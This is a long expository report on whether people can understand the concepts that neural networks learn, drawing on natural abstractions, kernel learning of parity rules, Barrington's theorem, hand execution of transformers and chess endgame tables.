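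Lillicrap and Kording doubt that good terms always exist. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules can never lose. Writers of instructional books on Go have long looked for such rules, largely without success. Lillicrap and Kording think this is because the rules of good play have a heavy tail, meaning that however many someone has learned, the remaining ones still contain a lot of useful information. Knowledge of everyday objects is similar. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, clowns often hold them, and one of them is red in a famous song. These facts don't follow from any general principle. On this view, much of what a capable network knows consists of incompressible regularities, and a new term would save little because it would seldom apply. They allow that someone may one day find an "intermediate language" in which people could write a strong Go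 program directly.

### More bits or more examples

Saying that a pattern takes more data in human terms can mean either that it takes more bits to state in human vocabulary or that people need more examples to learn it. The panel shows how far these two measures can diverge.

Each example shows the positions of all 20 switches and whether the lamp is lit. Because each example gives only one yes-or-no answer, reliably identifying one of 15,504 rules takes at least about 14 random examples. Twenty are nearly always enough. Any two parity rules disagree on exactly half of all settings, so a wrong rule has an even chance of predicting the lamp correctly on each example and about a one-in-a-million chance of being right on all 20. There are 15,503 wrong rules, so the expected number that fit all 20 examples is about 0.015.

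In principle, then, the number of examples needed is close to the number of bits. Many learners need far more because they predict the answer to a new case from the answers to similar cases. This fails for a parity rule, since changing a single switch can reverse the answer.

### Learning by similarity

*Kernel regression* is a simple and exact form of learning by similarity. A *kernel* is a function s(x, x′) that gives the similarity of two inputs, and so it is the learner's metric. After p examples, x₁ to x_p, the learner's prediction for a new input x is

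f(x) = a₁s(x, x₁) + a₂s(x, x₂) + … + a_p s(x, x_p),

where training chooses the numbers a₁ to a_p to fit the known answers.

Suppose the metric treats all switches alike, so that the similarity of two settings depends only on how many switches they agree on. Scale it so that the similarity of any setting to itself is 1. A standard theorem then splits the kernel into separate patterns:

s(x, x′) = λ₁φ₁(x)φ₁(x′) + λ₂φ₂(x)φ₂(x′) + …

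Each φ is an *eigenfunction*, a pattern of answers over all possible settings. Its *eigenvalue* λ, which is never negative, is the weight the metric gives to that pattern. For a metric of this kind, the eigenfunctions are the parity rules, one for every possible group of switches (*Strong inductive biases provably prevent harmless interpolation*, 2023). Each equals +1 when an even number of switches in its group are on and −1 when an odd number are on.

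Rules with the same number of switches have the same eigenvalue, because the metric treats all switches alike. When x′ = x, the left side of the equation is 1 and every φ(x)φ(x) on the right is also 1, so all the eigenvalues add up to 1. The 15,504 five-switch rules therefore have equal eigenvalues that add up to at most 1, so each eigenvalue is at most 1/15,504.

Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, worked out how quickly a learner picks up each eigenfunction. They averaged over random sets of examples. When the learner fits its examples perfectly, the fraction of the original error that remains in a pattern with eigenvalue λ is

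remaining error = 1 / [(1 + λp/t)² × (1 − pγ/t²)].

Here t is the sum of 1/(1/λ + p/t) over all the eigenfunctions, and γ is the sum of the squares of those terms. One can think of t as the amount of variation that the examples have not determined. It starts at 1 and falls as p grows.

The best metric for the panel, among those that treat all switches alike, puts its whole weight on the five-switch rules. Each of these then has λ = 1/N, where N is 15,504. The equation for t becomes

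t = N / (N + p/t),

and its solution is t = 1 − p/N. Putting this back into the other formulas gives γ = t²/N. The first bracket in the remaining error becomes 1/t² and the second becomes t, which leaves

remaining error = t = 1 − p/15,504.

So after 20 examples, which contain enough information to identify the rule, this learner still has 99.9 per cent of its original error. It needs 7,752 examples to remove half the error and all 15,504 to remove all of it. The learner does no better with a metric that also gives weight to rules with other numbers of switches.

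The formula of Bordelon and colleagues rests on an approximation, although it matched their simulations closely. Hsu (2025), in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*, reaches the same conclusion without approximating. A kernel method trained on p examples predicts with a combination of p functions, one for each example, and these functions don't depend on the labels. The 15,504 rules are all uncorrelated with one another, and p functions cannot combine to match more than p uncorrelated patterns. Any kernel method therefore needs nearly 14,000 examples to guarantee an error of at most 10 per cent on every five-switch rule.

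*The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a limit on the total of what it calls learnability. Each example adds at most one unit, and the metric determines how the learner divides the total among all the patterns it might learn. A metric can therefore favour one pattern only at the expense of others. At the extreme, a metric could count two settings as alike exactly when the five relevant switches have the same parity. The rule would then have an eigenvalue of 1, and one example would be enough to learn it. But a learner with that metric already has the concept, much as a person who knows the word "odd" does.

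These results apply directly to neural networks only if the networks are extremely wide, with very many units in each layer. Bordelon and colleagues use the known result that training such a network is equivalent to kernel regression with a particular kernel, which hardly changes during training. In their experiments, ordinary networks with 500 units in each hidden layer behaved similarly on artificial patterns. They learned a moderately complex pattern only after more than 200 examples, and did not learn a more complex one in the range tested. In other circumstances, a network of ordinary width can change its metric as it learns, and then it may need far fewer than 15,504 examples.

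People may have the same trouble with parity, since the hardest type in the category experiments was a parity rule on three features.

### Learners that do not go by similarity

A learner that doesn't rely on similarity can solve the panel quickly. It treats each switch as an unknown that equals 1 if the switch belongs to the rule and 0 if it doesn't. Each example then gives one equation, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and a computer can solve 20 independent equations for the 20 unknowns by the method taught in schools. *Demystifying Spectral Bias on Real-World Data* (2024) notes that the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the number of switches. But if the lamp is sometimes wrong, the equations contradict one another, and researchers believe that the number of examples needed for parity rules in general then grows exponentially. On a panel this small, a computer could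 still score all 15,504 rules and keep the best.

A person with access to the switches can find the five that matter more easily. She can turn everything off and then turn on one switch at a time, which takes 20 trials. Hsu points out that kernel methods cannot benefit in this way. The limit of nearly 14,000 examples holds even if the learner chooses all its examples in advance, whereas other methods that choose their examples can learn such rules from very few. Interpretability researchers can experiment on a network just as freely as she can on the switches, so they don't have to learn its concepts from random examples.

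One rule can even be shorter to state than another and much harder to learn. Suppose the panel has 21 switches and the lamp depends on whether an odd number of them are on. This rule is shorter than the five-switch one because it doesn't have to name any switches. Simon and colleagues prove that the kernels of fully connected networks are especially bad at learning it. By their formula, a learner with such a kernel needs more than half a million examples to bring its error down to a quarter.

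If people need many more examples than a model does to learn a pattern, this suggests that the two have different metrics, but it doesn't show that the pattern is long in human terms. Non-robust features, which help image classifiers classify photographs but which people do not notice, may be a real case of such a mismatch.

### Whether the world or the observer fixes the vocabulary

How often descriptions will become much longer when translated between people's terms and machines' terms depends on where those terms come from. Under the natural abstraction hypothesis, the world largely determines them. The rival view is that they reflect each learner's senses, limits and goals.

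*Abstractions are not Natural* uses a small game to argue that abstractions depend on the observer. A program receives a grid of six by six black or white pixels and moves a cursor that can change their colour. It scores a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. A program with plenty of memory can contain a separate instruction for each of the 36 pixels, but one that has to be short will use the terms "top half" and "bottom half". If points come instead from white pixels around the rim and black pixels in the middle, the useful terms become "rim" and "middle", although the grid and the need for brevity are the same. The post concludes that two systems need similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals to arrive at the same concepts. It argues that so many conditions bring the natural abstraction hypothesis close to the trivial statement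 that identical systems have identical concepts.

Wentworth replied in the comments that only some of these conditions are necessary. The two systems must share much the same environment, and each must need fairly general abilities. They don't need the same senses, since people cannot see infrared or radio waves but still formed concepts for them once they became capable enough. They don't need the same goals either, and he agreed that a lack of convergence between capable systems with different goals would count against his hypothesis. He accepted that a system can do without the natural concepts, but said it would then need enormous amounts of computation or data, or make wrong predictions. Another commenter suggested putting both programs on the same grid, where each would have to predict the other and would need the other's terms to do it.

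The pixel game is good evidence that goals affect which terms a learner uses. It is much weaker evidence that one learner can't acquire another's terms, because anyone who knows "top half" can learn "rim" in seconds. The post's other example is stronger: honeybees dance to tell one another where to find flowers, and people needed years of study to work out what the dances mean. But once someone had worked it out, others could learn it from a short description. In both cases people can hold the concept in mind, and most of the effort was in finding it.

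Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, tried to state exactly when translation is guaranteed. Their theorem concerns two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world. Each explains the connection between the parts by a hidden variable of her or his own. Alice wants to be sure that Bob's variable determines hers, whatever variable Bob has chosen. She can be sure of it only if her variable meets two conditions:

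- Mediation: once she knows its value, neither part tells her anything more about the other.
- Redundancy: she could work out its value from either part alone.

The temperature of a gas is the standard example. Two distant portions of gas at the same temperature have nothing else in common, and a thermometer in either one gives the temperature of both. Redundancy is necessary because Bob might use the complete state of one part as his variable, and Alice's variable must then follow from that part alone. Together the conditions are sufficient because Bob's variable accounts for everything the two parts have in common, including Alice's variable. The theorem also holds approximately when the conditions do.

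This result supports shared concepts, but it leaves out much of what is in dispute. Variables that meet both conditions do not always exist. The parity of five switches is about as far from redundant as possible, because if one switch is hidden, the other four give no information about the answer. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for parity, although people have that concept anyway. The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to agree in their predictions, but a superhuman model is interesting where it predicts things that people do not. Finally, the theorem guarantees that one variable determines the other, but not that the translation is short. Bob might have all the information he needs to work out Alice's concept and still need an immensely long procedure to do so.

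Lillicrap and Kording think the comparison with a gas is misleading for learned systems. A few numbers describe a gas well because its atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past. The cells of a brain may all be different, and each may carry traces of events since the animal was born. Lillicrap and Kording expect that no compact description of such a system could also perform its tasks, at least where the environment itself has no compact description. Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence against this view, including the many human concepts that researchers have found in neural networks and experiments that have successfully joined parts of separately trained networks. Neither side has measured how long a translation between a capable network's concepts and a person's would be.

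### Human concepts in a machine's terms

Translation may also be difficult in the opposite direction, though not necessarily equally difficult. The invariance theorem uses a separate interpreter for each direction, and one may be short while the other is very long. If a machine's only terms are of the form "all of these are on", expressing the human word "odd" takes 31 terms for five switches and more than a million for 20, unless the machine can define new terms.

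Wentworth describes this worry in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, where he tries to explain why Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, is more pessimistic than he is. In an extreme version, a faithful translation of a human concept into the machine's internal language might be too long to fit in the machine, so no one could give the machine a goal that depended on the concept. Wentworth calls this version oversimplified. In a more realistic version, the translation would fit but would be long, so anyone trying to instil it would have to get a great many details exactly right. He thinks there is about a 10 to 20 per cent chance that Yudkowsky is basically right to reject natural abstractions.

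Yudkowsky's reply was less sweeping than this summary. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, but he expected much larger differences from human concepts in those that depend on the thinker's own workings. For example, people often use the concept "easy to understand", but an AI might have nothing like effort and so no single matching concept. It might instead sort problems by which of several methods solves them. If he is right, K(x | H) would be small for concepts about the physical world and large for concepts about minds.

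### What length leaves open

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely by playing against itself, so the rules of the game, the training code and the random seed would be enough, in principle, to regenerate all its weights. The code fills only a few screens, so the network has a short description by this measure. But nobody can use that description to explain a move, because they would have to run the training first.

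Complexity also measures the total number of bits in a description, not how many a person needs at once. The 31-term sum is about 20 times as long as the 14-bit statement of the rule, but a person can work through it one term at a time. Someone who has the word "odd" only needs to go through the five switches and keep a running tally. A telephone directory could have the same complexity as The_Duck's 100,000 interdependent pages, even though its entries can be read separately.

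## Whether a small memory puts any concept out of reach

A person with a small working memory can use a telephone directory but could not make sense of The_Duck's 100,000 interdependent pages. Philosophers disagree about whether any real concept is like those pages, or whether patience, paper and practice can always make up for a small memory. Computer scientists have settled part of the question by proving how much a machine can do with almost no memory.

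### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are *universal explainers*, meaning that they can understand anything that any other being can. His argument starts from the fact that even quite simple computers are universal, and universal computers differ only in speed and storage. Deutsch thinks the same is true of minds, so if an alien understood more because it thought faster or remembered more, people could make up the difference with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. He thinks people with unlimited speed and storage could fail to understand something only if it had no explanation, and he regards the claim that such things exist as an appeal to the supernatural.

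In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing analysed computation by imagining a clerk who works with a pencil on squared paper. The clerk has a limited number of states of mind and sees only a few squares at once. Turing showed that one such clerk, with suitable instructions, can imitate any other. The clerk can do this with a small memory because the paper holds everything else.

Chunking also supports Deutsch's view, since Cowan found no limit on how large chunks can grow if they grow a few parts at a time. Stephen Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, describes mathematics as built in such steps, from numbers to functions to spaces of functions. In his experience, most higher abstractions don't feel different in kind once he understands them. He also points out that people can follow a nested phrase only if they can hold its unfinished outer parts in working memory. A mind with more words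 could replace many of these phrases with single words, so a larger vocabulary can partly make up for a smaller working memory.

*Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that many scientists once wrongly believed chemistry and physics could never explain life, and that people who declared something permanently mysterious have usually been wrong. The essay also argues that intelligence must contain regularities, because the brains that evolved to chip handaxes went on to design nuclear reactors. But it accepts that a large language model may have no short, complete description, since the machinery behind one behaviour could be in a thousand different places. It compares this to fire, which people understand very well even though nobody can say which splinter of a log will become the first ember to float away.

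Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a machine's concept *alien* if the machine's computation depends on it and nobody can effectively translate it into human terms. They also propose a Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which they liken to Deutsch's view. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence within some "explanatory complexity class", and in its weak form, they can understand most of the important behaviour. Both forms assume that people have plenty of time, concise explanations, memory devices and other tools. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no argument for either form, and they ask others to make the conjecture precise and then prove or refute it.

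The strong form is hard to refute because nobody has defined an explanatory complexity class. If someone found a concept that people could not understand, a defender could say it belonged to a higher class. The weak form is easier to test, for instance by measuring how much of the variation in a network's output an explanation accounts for. But an explanation could account for 95 per cent of the variation and still miss a wide concept that the network uses only on rare inputs.

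### Closed minds

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that any mind with a definite structure is bounded, because its structure allows some thoughts and rules out others. Colin McGinn gave this idea its best-known form in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a mind *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys can grasp things that rats cannot, and people can grasp things that monkeys cannot, but McGinn saw no reason to think that people are the first animals without such limits. He proposed that people are cognitively closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness.

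Neither argument is about the size of working memory. A rat with a hundred times the memory might still be unable to form the concept of a prime number. So even if McGinn is right that people can't explain consciousness, the reason may not be their small memory. Deutsch would reject the comparison with animals, since he thinks people, unlike rats, have crossed the threshold to universality.

The_Duck's argument does blame memory, because it concerns useful ideas that have no shorter version and that nobody could learn piece by piece.

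Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry replied to McGinn in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017). They distinguish being unable to represent the truth about something from being unable to find it intuitive. They argue that McGinn's evidence shows at most that people have the second problem. People can often represent what they can't picture, because notation, instruments and computers extend what a mind can represent. For example, physicists struggle to imagine what quantum mechanics describes, but they can write the theory down, calculate with it and check the answers.

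This reply doesn't settle whether someone has a concept if they can write it down but can't see how its parts fit together. In the same forum discussion as The_Duck, Armok_GoB imagined an immortal person simulating a superhuman AI by hand with a planet's worth of pencils and paper. The person and the paper together might understand whatever the AI understands, but Armok_GoB denied that the person alone would. We can at least work out how much this person would have to remember while following the simulation.

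### How width differs from length

Width is the least information that a procedure must hold at once. A convenient way to measure it is to count the states that the memory can be in. A memory with w states holds log₂ w bits. The input and the instructions aren't included, since they can be on paper.

Suppose a lamp lights when an odd number of 1,000 switches are on. A person can work out whether it will light by going along the row and remembering only whether the count so far is odd or even. This parity rule takes one bit of memory however many switches there are, although writing it as a sum, without the word "odd", would take about 10^301 terms for 1,000 switches.

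The *hidden weighted bit function* is just as short to state but behaves very differently. The switches are numbered from 1 to n. If k of them are on, the lamp lights exactly when switch k is on. If none are on, the lamp stays dark. In the row 01101, for example, three switches are on and switch 3 is one of them, so the lamp lights.

Now suppose that someone reads the settings aloud once and the listener can't write them down. If there are ten switches and two of the first five are on, the final count could be anything from 2 to 7. The lamp might therefore depend on switch 2, 3, 4 or 5, so the listener has to remember all four settings. *Zero-Error Affine, Unitary, and Probabilistic OBDDs* (2017) cites a proof that, for n switches, any procedure of this kind needs at least 2^(n/5)/n memory states, even if the listener chooses the order of the switches beforehand. For 1,000 switches, this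 comes to at least 190 bits, or about 57 decimal digits.

The same task is easy with a printed list. The person goes through the list once to count the switches that are on, then looks up the switch with that number. This takes about ten bits of memory, enough to hold a three-digit number.

| Rule for 1,000 switches | Memory needed if the settings are read aloud once | Memory needed with a printed list |
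|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Hidden weighted bit | at least 190 bits | about 10 bits |

The paper in this example helps only because the person can look at the input again; they write nothing on it. *On the Relative Succinctness of Sentential Decision Diagrams* (2018) describes a related function for which rereading also helps. Its diagrams grow exponentially with the input if they read the input once in a fixed order, but only in proportion to n² if they can read it twice. The type of diagram also matters. *SDDs are Exponentially More Succinct than OBDDs* (2016) shows that the hidden weighted bit function has a small diagram of a more flexible type.

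For a listener, who can't tell which settings will matter until the end, the hidden weighted bit function seems like The_Duck's pages. But a reader can turn back, so heavy cross-references between pages don't prove great width. The_Duck would need pages that a reader couldn't manage even by rereading them as often as she likes.

### Width without a time limit

If the person has unlimited time, three memory states are enough for any rule about any number of switches. Her instructions list every setting that lights the lamp. She compares the switches with the first setting on the list, one switch at a time, then with the second setting, and so on. She only has to remember whether the current setting still matches, the current setting has failed to match, or an earlier setting matched completely.

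For 20 switches, this could take about 21 million comparisons. For 300 switches, the list could have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. Such a list is no more enlightening than a chess endgame table, which gives the result of every position without a reason. But the procedure proves that a small memory by itself never puts a yes-or-no rule out of reach. If width meant only the least memory needed to apply a rule, every rule would have a width of less than two bits, and irreducibly wide concepts of this kind could not exist. Width is useful only when combined with a limit on the number of steps.

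It then matters how many extra steps a small memory requires. The majority function reports whether more than half the switches are on. Borodin, Dolev, Fich and Paul conjectured in 1983 that computing it with a fixed number of states takes exponentially many steps, and Barrington disproved this in *Bounded Width Branching Programs* (1986). He illustrated the problem with a chimpanzee that knows a fixed set of symbols and can't count. It sees one black or white square at a time through a window, and it follows a list of instructions such as "if the state is a and the square is black, change the state to b". Barrington proved that a reasonably short list can make the chimpanzee decide which colour is in the majority. The intuition behind the conjecture was that it seems obvious no short list could make such an animal count the black squares.

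### Barrington's theorem

The theorem is about functions that a shallow circuit can compute. A circuit is built from gates, each of which takes one or two yes-or-no inputs and gives one output, such as whether both inputs are on. The circuit's *depth* is the number of gates in its longest chain. A function belongs to the class *NC¹* if circuits can compute it with a depth proportional to the logarithm of the number of inputs, so that doubling the inputs adds only a fixed amount to the depth. The class includes parity, majority and the hidden weighted bit function.

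Barrington proved that five memory states are enough to compute every function in NC¹, using a list of instructions whose length is at most a fixed power of the number of switches. Each instruction names one switch and specifies how to change the state if that switch is on and how to change it if it is off. Many instructions may name the same switch. *Barrington's Theorem* (2008), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, calls this result amazing because five states hold less than three bits, yet they are enough to work out whether most of the switches are on.

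The proof can be followed with a coin on a board with five places. The coin starts at place 1, and its place is the only thing that anyone remembers. The following four steps test whether switches A and B are both on:

1. If A is on, move the coin along the cycle 1→2→3→4→5→1.
2. If B is on, move it along the cycle 1→3→5→4→2→1.
3. If A is on, move it backwards along the first cycle.
4. If B is on, move it backwards along the second cycle.

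| Switches on | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| A only | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If only one switch is on, the backward move cancels the forward one and the coin returns to place 1. If both are on, the moves interfere with each other and the coin ends at place 3.

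Two states would be enough for this small task, but the five-place method can be nested. When both switches are on, the four steps together move every place along a new cycle of all five places. Otherwise, every place stays where it is. The four steps therefore behave like a single step that tests "A and B". A larger program can use them wherever that test is needed, after relabelling the places to get the required cycle. "Not" adds no instructions, since the last instruction can include a fixed extra move, and "or" can be built from "and" and "not". Each extra layer of gates multiplies the number of instructions by four, so a circuit of depth d needs at most 4^d instructions. Because d grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, 4^d grows as a power of that number.

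A balanced formula that combines 1,024 inputs has a depth of ten, so Barrington's program for it needs up to about a million instructions. For a formula of size s, the program's length is about s². Cai and Lipton (1994), in *Subquadratic Simulations of Balanced Formulae by Branching Programs*, reduced the length to about s^1.811, or roughly 280,000 instructions for 1,024 inputs, ignoring constant factors. They report that Richard Cleve later brought the exponent as close to 1 as desired by using a larger but still fixed number of states, so a bigger memory saves steps.

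Bravyi, Yoder and Maslov (2020), in *Efficient ancilla-free reversible and quantum circuits for the Hidden Weighted Bit function*, found a similar reduction. They studied reversible circuits, where later steps can undo any earlier one and the only workspace is the input plus any spare bits the designer adds. A version of the hidden weighted bit function takes about n log n gates with a few spare bits. In every known design without spare bits, the number of gates grew exponentially, and researchers commonly believed that no better design existed. Bravyi and colleagues used Barrington's theorem to build a circuit that has no spare bits and uses about n^6.42 gates. For 1,000 inputs, again ignoring constant factors, adding fewer than 20 spare bits reduces the number of gates from about 10^19 to about 10,000.

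Specialists twice expected a shortage of memory to require exponentially many steps, and both times someone found a far shorter procedure. An interpretability researcher who can't find a narrow procedure for something a network does has weaker evidence that none exists than these specialists had for their expectations.

### Running a transformer by hand

The *transformer* is the type of network used in today's large language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes a list of numbers for each token through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention combines information from different tokens by taking weighted sums. One pass through all the layers, called a *forward pass*, produces a prediction, such as the next token.

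Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved a limit on what a forward pass can compute. They assumed that the precision of each number in the network, in bits, is proportional to log n, where n is the number of tokens. Numbers this short have few possible values, so a shallow circuit can handle any operation on a few of them by listing all the cases. The weighted sums need *threshold gates*, which turn on when at least a given number of their inputs are on. The whole pass becomes a circuit of threshold gates whose depth depends on the number of layers and doesn't grow with the length of the text. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) restates the limit by showing that any such transformer, once trained, is equivalent to a formula in a logic that can express whether something holds for most positions in the text. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical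 Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) still starts from this limit.

Combined with Barrington's theorem, the limit implies that a person could in principle execute a transformer's forward pass with almost no working memory. Ordinary gates can imitate a threshold gate by counting its active inputs, which takes a depth proportional to the logarithm of the number of inputs. A fixed number of threshold layers therefore becomes a circuit of logarithmic depth, which places the forward pass in NC¹. By Barrington's theorem, five memory states are then enough to compute each bit of the output. The person would only need to keep a finger on the current instruction and remember one of five symbols. This conclusion is this report's inference, and neither Barrington nor Merrill and Sabharwal draw it.

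Merrill and Sabharwal's result describes how circuits grow as texts get longer, so it gives no useful bound for a particular network and length of text. It also doesn't cover a model that reads its own earlier output, as chatbots do when they write an answer token by token. The person could handle such a model by writing down each token and starting the next pass with the longer text, though the number of passes would grow with the length of the answer.

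The number of steps is enormous. It is a power of the length of the text, and the exponent grows with the number of layers. If a network has 24 layers, for example, and each becomes a chain of only 20 gates, the total depth is 480, and Barrington's construction allows up to 4^480 instructions, or about 10^289. Writing intermediate results on paper makes the work far shorter, but it is still very long. A network with a billion weights does about a billion multiplications for each token. Someone who did one every ten seconds without sleeping would need more than 300 years to produce one token.

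UMass' *Lecture 17* describes a memory between these extremes. A machine with memory proportional to log n bits, where n is the length of the input, can solve exactly the problems that have branching diagrams of moderate size, because it only has to keep track of its place in the diagram. Remembering one position in a text of 2,048 tokens takes 11 bits. Merrill and Sabharwal note that a forward pass is no harder than finding out whether a path connects two points in a network of links, which a machine can do by holding a few such positions. Executing a transformer therefore takes a modest amount of memory by human standards, even without the five-state trick.

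### Executing and understanding

The chimpanzee with a correct list of instructions would reliably say whether most of the squares were black, but it would not understand what a majority is. Similarly, the person who works through 300 years of multiplications would know which token the network predicts but might have no idea why. Deutsch is clearly right about execution, but The_Duck was writing about understanding, which requires more.

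Someone who understands a pattern can usually predict new cases without carrying out the whole computation, but sometimes no one can. Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if the only general way to find out what it will do is to run it step by step, and he thinks such processes are common in nature. No brain of any size could find a general shortcut for them, though a bigger brain might hold more of what he calls "pockets of reducibility", the partial regularities that do allow shortcuts. So when people can't predict a network without running it, this is evidence of a specifically human limit only if some other mind could do better.

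People who understand a procedure can also say what its intermediate results mean. In the parity tally, the remembered bit always means "odd so far" or "even so far". The coin's place on the five-place board has no fixed meaning. After step 2, the coin is at place 1 if A and B are both on, but also if both are off. Its place doesn't distinguish these opposite cases, and the program works only because later steps check the switches again. So although both procedures are very narrow, only the tally explains its answer.

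A five-state program for a transformer would be uninformative in the same way. It would also fail Ayonrinde and Jaburi's test for a faithful explanation, because its intermediate states would not correspond to anything in the network's layers. Someone could follow every step of the program without encountering the network's concepts.

Finally, a person has to reach this understanding within a lifetime. One step a second, eight hours a day, for 50 years comes to about 525 million steps. With five states and Barrington's original construction, that is enough for formulas up to 14 gates deep. Real people have more than five states and can learn shortcuts, so this is not an estimate of the human limit. But it suggests a workable definition. A concept is irreducibly wide for people if every procedure narrow enough for their working memory, using any terms they could learn, would take more steps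 than a lifetime allows.

### What each side still has to defend

Deutsch's universality implies that people with enough paper can simulate any other mind, but not that they can understand it. For that, he also has to assume that anything that can be simulated and has an explanation breaks up into parts that make sense separately and are few enough for a person to learn. He says the obstacle to understanding a subject is either a shortage of memory, which tools can fix, or the lack of any explanation, but a subject might also have an explanation that takes a human mind 10,000 years to absorb. A computer could do the work faster, but Deutsch would then have to say how a person comes to understand the computer's result.

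The strong form of Explanatory Optimism requires the same premise to hold for everything important in a network, and the weak form requires it to hold for most of what is important. Chess chunks and the history of mathematics are evidence for the premise in areas where people have already succeeded. They are weaker evidence for it when a network's concepts are unfamiliar, because people built up the ideas in chess and mathematics themselves, layer by layer, and kept the steps they could follow.

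McGinn and Fodor would have to show that the limits they describe come from a small memory rather than from the kinds of concept people can form. Those who blame memory, as The_Duck does, have to explain why people could not come to understand in small steps a pattern that a network computes in small steps. A unit in a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a simple function to the total. A person with paper can do the same by keeping a running total, so no step requires her to hold too much in mind. A pessimist therefore has to argue that the difficulty lies in understanding what the intermediate totals mean. For example, there might be millions of them, each making sense only in combination with thousands of others.

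Mathematicians have proved impossibility results of this kind in restricted settings, such as the one for a listener who hears the switches once, but not for a reader who can return to the page, invent new words and study for years. A proof for such a reader would require a precise definition of an intermediate result that means something to a person, and neither side has given one.

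## Chess endgame tables and proofs too long to survey

Nobody has a full list of what a capable neural network knows, so it is hard to check how much of that knowledge people could understand. Chess positions with only a few pieces left are easier to study, because computers have worked out the correct result for each one. Some mathematical proofs can be studied in a similar way, because a computer has checked every step and researchers can ask how much of the whole proof a person understands.

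### Working backwards from checkmate

An *endgame table* lists every legal arrangement of a given set of chess pieces. For each arrangement, it gives the result if both sides play perfectly, and usually the number of moves to a win. A small example is king and queen against king. Because the board is symmetrical, a program need only consider ten squares for the black king. With at most 60 squares for the white king and 62 for the queen, there are at most 37,200 arrangements. The program considers each one twice, once with White to move and once with Black to move.

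The program then works backwards:

1. It finds every position in which Black is already checkmated.
2. It finds every position in which White can move to one of those. White wins these in one move.
3. It finds every position in which Black has legal moves but all of them lead to positions that White wins. Black has lost these too.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with the longer list of lost positions until it finds nothing new.

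Any position left over is a draw, since White cannot force checkmate from it. A person can check a single entry by looking up the positions one move later, so checking is narrow in this report's sense.

Each extra piece multiplies the number of positions by about 60. The tables are now complete for up to seven pieces, including the kings, and cover 424 trillion positions. Some forced wins take more than 500 moves.

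### Two bishops against a knight

In 1983 the computer scientist Ken Thompson built a table for king and two bishops against king and knight. Chess theorists had considered this ending a draw. The table proved that the bishops generally win, if one ignores the rule that lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

John Roycroft, a British endgame specialist who had advised Thompson on such programs, then studied the ending at length. From April 1984 to October 1985 he worked with the artificial intelligence researcher Donald Michie in Edinburgh and Glasgow, and his paper "Expert Against Oracle" appeared in 1988. He was in a nearly ideal position to test whether a person can learn what a machine has computed, because the table could correct any move he tried. If someone in that position mastered the ending, it would show that a person can hold the concepts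 it requires in memory. Failure would be much harder to interpret, because the student might have needed more time or better terms, or there might have been no compact method to find.

What counts as mastery also matters. In The Spectator's *Brace of bishops*, a columnist recalled reaching the ending of two bishops against a knight when theory still called it a draw. He had no idea of the correct strategy and tried to crowd the black king and knight into a corner. He won the knight in 25 moves, half the number the rules allowed, but still wanted someone with a database to tell him how well he had played. His vague plan was enough to beat one human opponent, though it might have failed against perfect defence.

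Beginners learn to win with king and rook against king by shutting the lone king into a smaller and smaller rectangle. This always works if they do it carefully, but it often takes longer than necessary. The endgame table contains the quickest win from every position, which nobody needs to know to win the game, so a person who can't reproduce the table may still understand the ending perfectly well. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) uses endgame tables to find mistakes in recorded games between people. Such a study can show how often players spoil a win or a draw, but not whether they lacked a concept or merely miscalculated.

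### Gwern's argument and the reply

In an online discussion of superintelligence, one participant argued that superhuman chess is still mostly comprehensible. People can watch the games of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, and see roughly what it is doing. The writer Gwern replied that endgame tables are "just plain inscrutable". When a table plays out a checkmate in 50 moves, he argued, any sense of understanding it is largely illusory. The moves are "brute facts determined by the totality of the game tree", with no small explanation like the one for a knight fork. He thought even an arbitrarily intelligent mind would probably find nothing to understand, just as there is no particular reason why the billionth digit of pi is what it is.

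The comparison with pi is apt, but it shows that the tables are not random. A short program can calculate the digits of pi, and the rules of chess and the four steps above are enough to regenerate every endgame table, so the tables have a very short description by Kolmogorov's measure. Gwern's claim is better understood as saying that no method is much faster than working through the positions. If he is right, the tables resemble incompressible regularities for anyone who can't do the computation, and a larger working memory would not reveal a reason behind the moves.

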